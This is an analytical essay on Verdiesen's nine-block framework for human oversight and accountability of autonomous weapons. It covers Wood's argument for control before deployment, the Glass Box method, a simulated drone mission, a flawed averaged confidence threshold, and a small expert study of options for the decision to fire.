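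The authors could answer that this gap is avoidable because engineers can give a weapon a recorder, whereas the gaps in blocks 2 and 5 affect every weapon that fits the definition. They also claim to have found "at least" two gaps and expect later work to look for others. But armies cannot count on access to the software. Verdiesen writes that manufacturers' ownership of it often prevents outsiders from examining it, and that the people monitoring a weapon may lack the technical background to understand its internal logic. She therefore treats the weapon as a black box and monitors only its observable behaviour and the procedures around it. This is a sensible way around the technical gap, although the prosecutor still would not know why the drone fired.

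### Whether control beforehand is enough

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, challenges the assumption that an empty block 5 is a problem. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, he defends weapons that humans can neither guide nor override after deployment. He argues mainly against groups such as Human Rights Watch, which want human control over each attack. He regards this demand as a disguised ban that would also prohibit anti-missile systems few people object to.

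In Wood's view, people control such a weapon by narrowing what it can do before they release it. They can limit its range, its munitions and the time and place of its mission. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but cannot tell them from heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or send it at night, when the farmers are at home but the tanks are still deployed. She can also set its targeting parameters, for instance by requiring a match from several sensors, raising the confidence threshold or uploading a list of markings that identify objects it must not attack. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she might switch off the seismic sensor.

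Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires humans only in the policy loop. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot control where each fragment goes and knows that civilians may be inside, but he still controls the grenade. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending". He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to analysts who may come to defer to it. An army that uses such software can formally fill block 5 by having a human approve every strike, even if that human exercises very little judgement.

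Wood also rejects the tracking condition. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for more heat, yet Wood says that it remains under his control and that any fault is his. He adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons. The thermostat example is not decisive, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that Wood lacks the morally significant kind of control they were describing if his thermostat chills a sick visitor. His legal point is stronger, but it doesn't settle whether the law requires enough of weapons.

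Wood relies on blocks 4 and 7 of the grid, where commanders set limits and enter criteria. This seems enough for a weapon that hunts tanks in an empty desert, and Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum come close to his position when they say that existing instruments can limit an operation's area and duration. The drone above the road is a harder case. It looks for armed people in a place where herders and fighters may both walk by day, and it is far from clear which operating hours or which sensor would allow it to tell a stick from a rifle.

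Wood's argument also holds only if deployers understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects and the weapon does not keep learning in the field. Somebody has to check that these conditions are met. He also assumes that everyone acts in good faith, arguing that rules would not matter to people acting in bad faith. But much of the need for oversight comes from people who mean to obey the law and are careless, overconfident or reluctant to admit a mistake. A commander who overestimates the drone will draw the wrong restricted zone in good faith. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it with gross negligence. If so, showing that a commander had meaningful control does little to show that she used it properly.

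His case therefore weakens the demand to fill block 5 much more than the demand to fill block 2. After the goatherd's death, the commander could give a real account of her decision by explaining why she chose that road, that hour and those settings. Holding her to account would still require a forum entitled to ask for that explanation and an independent record to check it against.

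## How the framework was tested, cited and received

Verdiesen turned to the Glass Box, a method that Andrea Aler Tubella, Virginia Dignum and two colleagues published in 2019, to produce a record that a forum could check. Its users turn values into checkable requirements, then test a system by examining only its inputs and outputs. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (2021), Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum adapted the method to military drones and proposed using it to fill the gaps in blocks 2 and 5. Verdiesen's dissertation extends their adaptation to autonomous weapons.

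### From values to checks

The first stage, interpretation, takes place before deployment. The people involved in a mission, ideally including its operators and a lawyer, turn a value such as lawfulness into norms, and then turn the norms into requirements specific enough to test. Lawfulness might become "obey the flight rules", which might become "stay below 120 metres". Meeting a requirement "counts as" meeting the norm above it only in a particular context, so a new area or purpose needs new norms. Verdiesen and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the organisation think afresh about each deployment.

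In the observation stage, each requirement gets one or more tests, from a yes-or-no check to a statistical analysis. These results then determine the results at the levels above. For example, if the log shows the drone at 150 metres, it has broken the height requirement and therefore the flight rules, so it fails on lawfulness. Anyone can trace that failure back to the height requirement. Thorough checks can delay operations, so an organisation may run some of them only at random intervals. In the review stage that follows, a forum questions an actor about the results and passes its findings on to whoever writes the next set of norms.

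Verdiesen and colleagues map these stages onto the three columns of the grid. Interpretation covers the blocks before deployment, and review covers those after it. In the middle column, observation provides monitoring in block 2 and verification in block 8, but they treat block 5, between them, as a black box. Even in theory, therefore, the method gives the operator no new way to understand or influence the drone in flight.

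Much depends on the "counts as" step. If the planners decide that holding a long object at shoulder height counts as being armed, the drone could pass every test and still kill the goatherd. The Glass Box cannot detect a bad interpretation, but it does require the planners to write theirs down, so a prosecutor could ask who chose that criterion and why. This improves accountability without requiring anyone to understand the drone's software.

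### A simulated flight with nobody watching

To show that the method could work in practice, the team simulated a mission. They left out the armed drone above the road because, as Verdiesen explains, some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on an autonomous weapon. Their drone is unarmed and gathers intelligence over the area. It has to obey three norms:

- stay within the area of operation;
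- avoid the restricted operating zone;
- avoid the electronic-warfare threat.

The team built the simulation in Coloured Petri Nets, a language for modelling processes. A Petri net represents a process as states and events, with tokens that move between states as events occur. In a coloured net, the tokens also carry data. They based the simulation's steps on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on an American manual for unmanned aircraft.

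Before the flight, the process checks that a map is available and the weather is good enough, then goes through the three norms. If the boundaries of the area of operation are missing, for example, it loops back to request them. Once everything is in place, it calculates a flight path, seeks approval and requests a drone. After the flight, people check by hand whether the drone followed the norms and its flight path. The results, including any violations, go into a debrief report.

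Verdiesen and colleagues assume that communication with the drone in flight is impossible, perhaps because of jamming or a failed network, so no one monitors it between take-off and landing. They acknowledge that nobody can then detect a violation as it happens or intervene. The result, which they call a "toy example", shows that an army can set criteria beforehand and check them afterwards. Verdiesen describes software that could have computed every state the model can reach, and she suggests asking drone experts whether the modelled steps match real ones. She leaves both evaluations to later work.

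This appears to close only part of the gap during deployment. The dissertation places the coordinates of the three zones in block 2 and the inspection of the flight path in block 8, both in the middle column. But people enter the coordinates before take-off and inspect the path after landing, so this work belongs in the columns on either side. A reliable log would still let people reconstruct the flight afterwards, but nothing in the simulation makes the check independent. The forum is the mission debrief, in which the armed forces appear to examine their own flight, so block 2 still lacks an outside monitor. Verdiesen seems to accept this, since her closing chapter still lists an instrument for block 2 as "crucial" future work.

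Another limit is that all three norms concern where the drone flies. An armed drone could kill the goatherd inside the area of operation, well away from both forbidden zones, and the debrief would show no violations. Requirements about targets would be much harder to write and test, and Verdiesen wants later versions to cover "fuzzier norms" and human rights.

The dissertation also identifies the drone as the actor in block 6, whose conduct the debrief should discuss. This doesn't fit Bovens's definition, because a drone can supply data but cannot justify anything, and grounding it is a consequence only for the people who wanted to use it. It also conflicts with a principle that Verdiesen quotes in her first chapter from the United Nations expert group on these weapons: "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

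The label may just be loose, since the 2021 article does not use it and explicitly applies norms to operators as well as drones. Putting the mission commander in block 6 would fix the example and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged. But the error is worth correcting, because an army that copied the scheme as it stands could hold a debrief after every flight without requiring a person to explain a decision.

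### A threshold that passes on average

Verdiesen returns to the armed drone for a second example. Behind the rock are three people aiming weapons at the soldiers. The drone may fire if facial recognition identifies them as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence. It reports 99% and attacks. When the Ministry of Defence reviews the strike, it finds that the software had identified two of them with 100% confidence and the other with only 97%. An outside auditing committee then examines the technical requirements and discovers that the drone had applied the threshold to the group's average:

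(97 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 99

The group passes even though one of its members does not. This flaw gets worse as groups get larger. If everyone else scores 100%, the average still reaches 99% as long as that member scores at least 100 minus the group's size. The member could score as low as 90% in a group of ten, or 50% in a group of fifty.

The averaging rule can still limit the expected number of mistaken identifications across a group. If the scores are accurate probabilities, which confidence scores from recognition software often aren't, the expected number for the group behind the rock is 0.03, the same as if all three people had scored exactly 99%. But averaging lets all of that risk fall on one person, which a threshold for each individual prevents. Choosing between the two rules is a moral decision about whom the threshold protects, and "99% confidence" doesn't specify which rule to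 use. In the Glass Box, that decision belongs in the interpretation stage.

If the drone reports only a single figure for the group, observing its outputs would not catch the problem, because the figure is 99% and the drone passes the test. An assessment of the damage would not reveal the averaging either, since it would find only three dead people and perhaps their weapons. If the drone logged a score for each person, observers could spot the 97% without opening the software. But somebody would have to ask for individual scores in advance, and anyone who thought of that would probably have written the threshold for individuals in the first place. The auditors succeed because they examine the requirement itself as well as the drone's compliance with it. This is a good argument for giving an outside body access to technical documents as well as logs.

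To turn the finding into a change, Verdiesen uses a framework for feedback systems that Gigler and colleagues developed in 2014 from a literature review and practice at the World Bank. It covers the purpose of the feedback, the people involved, the process, the tools and the environment. In this case, the developer modifies the software, and a committee that reviews the legality of new weapons assesses the drone before it flies again. Verdiesen argues that such reviews should be more frequent for weapons that make decisions autonomously.

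This would probably prevent the same mistake from happening again, but it does not amount to accountability. Nobody in the example has to explain why the drone used an average, and Verdiesen does not say whether the third person really belonged to the opposing group. The review only fixes the weapon, while a forum in Bovens's sense would also question whoever wrote or approved the requirement.

### What the experts preferred

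The interpretation stage starts from values, which Verdiesen tried to get from experts. During the COVID-19 restrictions she invited 33 to an online discussion, and 14 took part, in two sessions. Two filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, which left 12 usable results. The participants came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, research, industry, policy-making and a non-governmental organisation.

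The participants read the scenario of the drone above the road and ranked six options from most to least acceptable. They then noted which values each option promoted or threatened, discussed these values and ranked the options again. The table gives the combined rankings.

| Option | What the weapon does | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
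| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| E | Identifies all three people by their faces with 99% confidence and asks permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and fires automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Identifies all three people by their faces with 99% confidence and fires automatically | 5 | 4 |
| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only options C and D changed places. Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but this is more than the study can support. With 12 people, one or two changed answers might be enough to reverse two neighbouring options. The study also had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion in between. Most participants replied that they had not changed their order or had not meant to. Verdiesen takes this as a sign that some changed it unconsciously,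 but they may just have been inconsistent.

The stable part of the ranking is more informative. In the three most acceptable options, a human decides whether to fire. C and D, the only options that describe an autonomous weapon under the Dutch definition, ranked below every option that left the decision to a person. The sample is too small to represent expert opinion, but nothing in it suggests that these experts would have been satisfied with limits set before launch.

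Participants also disagreed about what the 99% figure meant. A computer-vision expert thought it too uncertain, whereas military participants without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable. A commander could therefore in good faith approve a threshold that an engineer would reject. Participants also named values missing from the 16 on Verdiesen's list, including distinction, necessity and precaution. These are basic terms in the law of armed conflict, so their absence is a serious flaw in a study meant to supply norms for weapons.

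Verdiesen asked four other experts to check the results. Two replied, and both considered the results usable in their own work. She did not use the values from the discussion in the simulation, which relied on existing Dutch rules. She is convinced that people could translate those values into observable norms, but so far she has tried the parts of the method separately and has not taken a value from discussion through to norm, test and review.

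### What remains to be validated

Verdiesen revised the grid after comments from academic, military and industry experts, and journals peer-reviewed parts of the work. But she writes that the framework still needs to be validated with a structured scientific method, and says she lacked the time for this. The same applies to the simulation and the feedback procedure.

She had also applied the grid to only one kind of case, an aerial weapon in a tactical setting. A strategic setting might raise different oversight problems, and she suggests trying the framework on self-driving cars, firefighting and disaster relief. Such trials would show whether the nine blocks are useful elsewhere, but testing whether the framework improves accountability would require something like comparing how well investigators reconstruct the same incident with and without it.

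Her policy recommendations are modest compared with her diagnosis. She advises governments to reconsider their military control instruments, since autonomous weapons may require new training, design methods and institutions. She wants states to share their best practices alongside the international standard for weapon reviews. She also recommends value discussions for other public decisions, such as the redevelopment of a local park. She does not specify in these recommendations which body should monitor a weapon during deployment, what access it should have or to whom it should report.

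### Use by the authors and work by others

The best-documented uses of the framework are by its developers. They applied it in the 2021 drone study, and Verdiesen (2022) presented it at a conference on artificial intelligence, ethics and society in *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. These uses are evidence of continued development, but little evidence of whether other scholars find the grid useful or correct.

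In her dissertation, Verdiesen compares the framework with three other attempts to make meaningful human control practical. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules that match the required level of human control to the weapon and its setting. A defensive weapon that attacks only objects, in a well-structured environment, might need only a supervisor who can abort its attacks. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues build on the tracking and tracing conditions and ask, among other things, that the people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines the design of the weapon with the military planning around it.

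Verdiesen places all three in the socio-technical layer and objects that they disregard governance. This objection seems too hasty, at least for Umbrello, who argues that the usual idea of a fully autonomous weapon is disconnected from how armed forces plan and make decisions. On Verdiesen's own account, he spreads control across a network of people before deployment. Her objection is stronger if it means that, as she describes them, none of the three requires a forum with the power to demand an explanation. The comparison does not show what these scholars think of her work. Umbrello knew of the framework, because he was the academic editor of the 2021 drone article, but editing the article does not mean he endorsed it.

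*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) discusses much of the same subject matter without citing Verdiesen. Kwik's framework includes awareness of the weapon and its surroundings, control over the context, predictability and accountability. Kwik warns of poorly trained operators and of people who trust a machine too much, problems close to those in Verdiesen's socio-technical gap. But Kwik links accountability to what a person knew and intended, and considers it unfair to hold someone accountable who had neither knowledge nor intent. Accountability in this sense is closer to blameworthiness than to Bovens's duty to explain. Kwik also places the main responsibility on the person who decides to deploy the weapon, which would supply the human actor missing from Verdiesen's simulation.

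*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) is directly relevant to the empty block 2. It notes that the delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out can let a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did, and that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its legal responsibility and disclose none of it at home. It proposes a procedure for notifying the legislature through the bodies that democracies already have for overseeing classified activities. Such a body could receive the drone's log without making it public, and would be independent of the unit that flew the mission. It would still learn of the strike only afterwards, so the procedure would do more to strengthen the check on the operator's account than to provide supervision during the attack.

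None of these works is a sustained critique of the nine-block grid, and Kwik's silence does not indicate acceptance or rejection. The framework's connection with the United Nations talks is similarly limited. Verdiesen attended the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons as a member of the Dutch delegation, but this is not evidence that the grid influenced the group's work. The group's principle that humans must retain responsibility applies across a weapon's life cycle, which fits the grid's division into before, during and after, but the principle dates from 2018, two years before the framework's main paper. States could agree on the group's September 2026 characterisation of these weapons and still disagree about who may question a commander after a strike, or whether anyone outside the armed forces should see the log.
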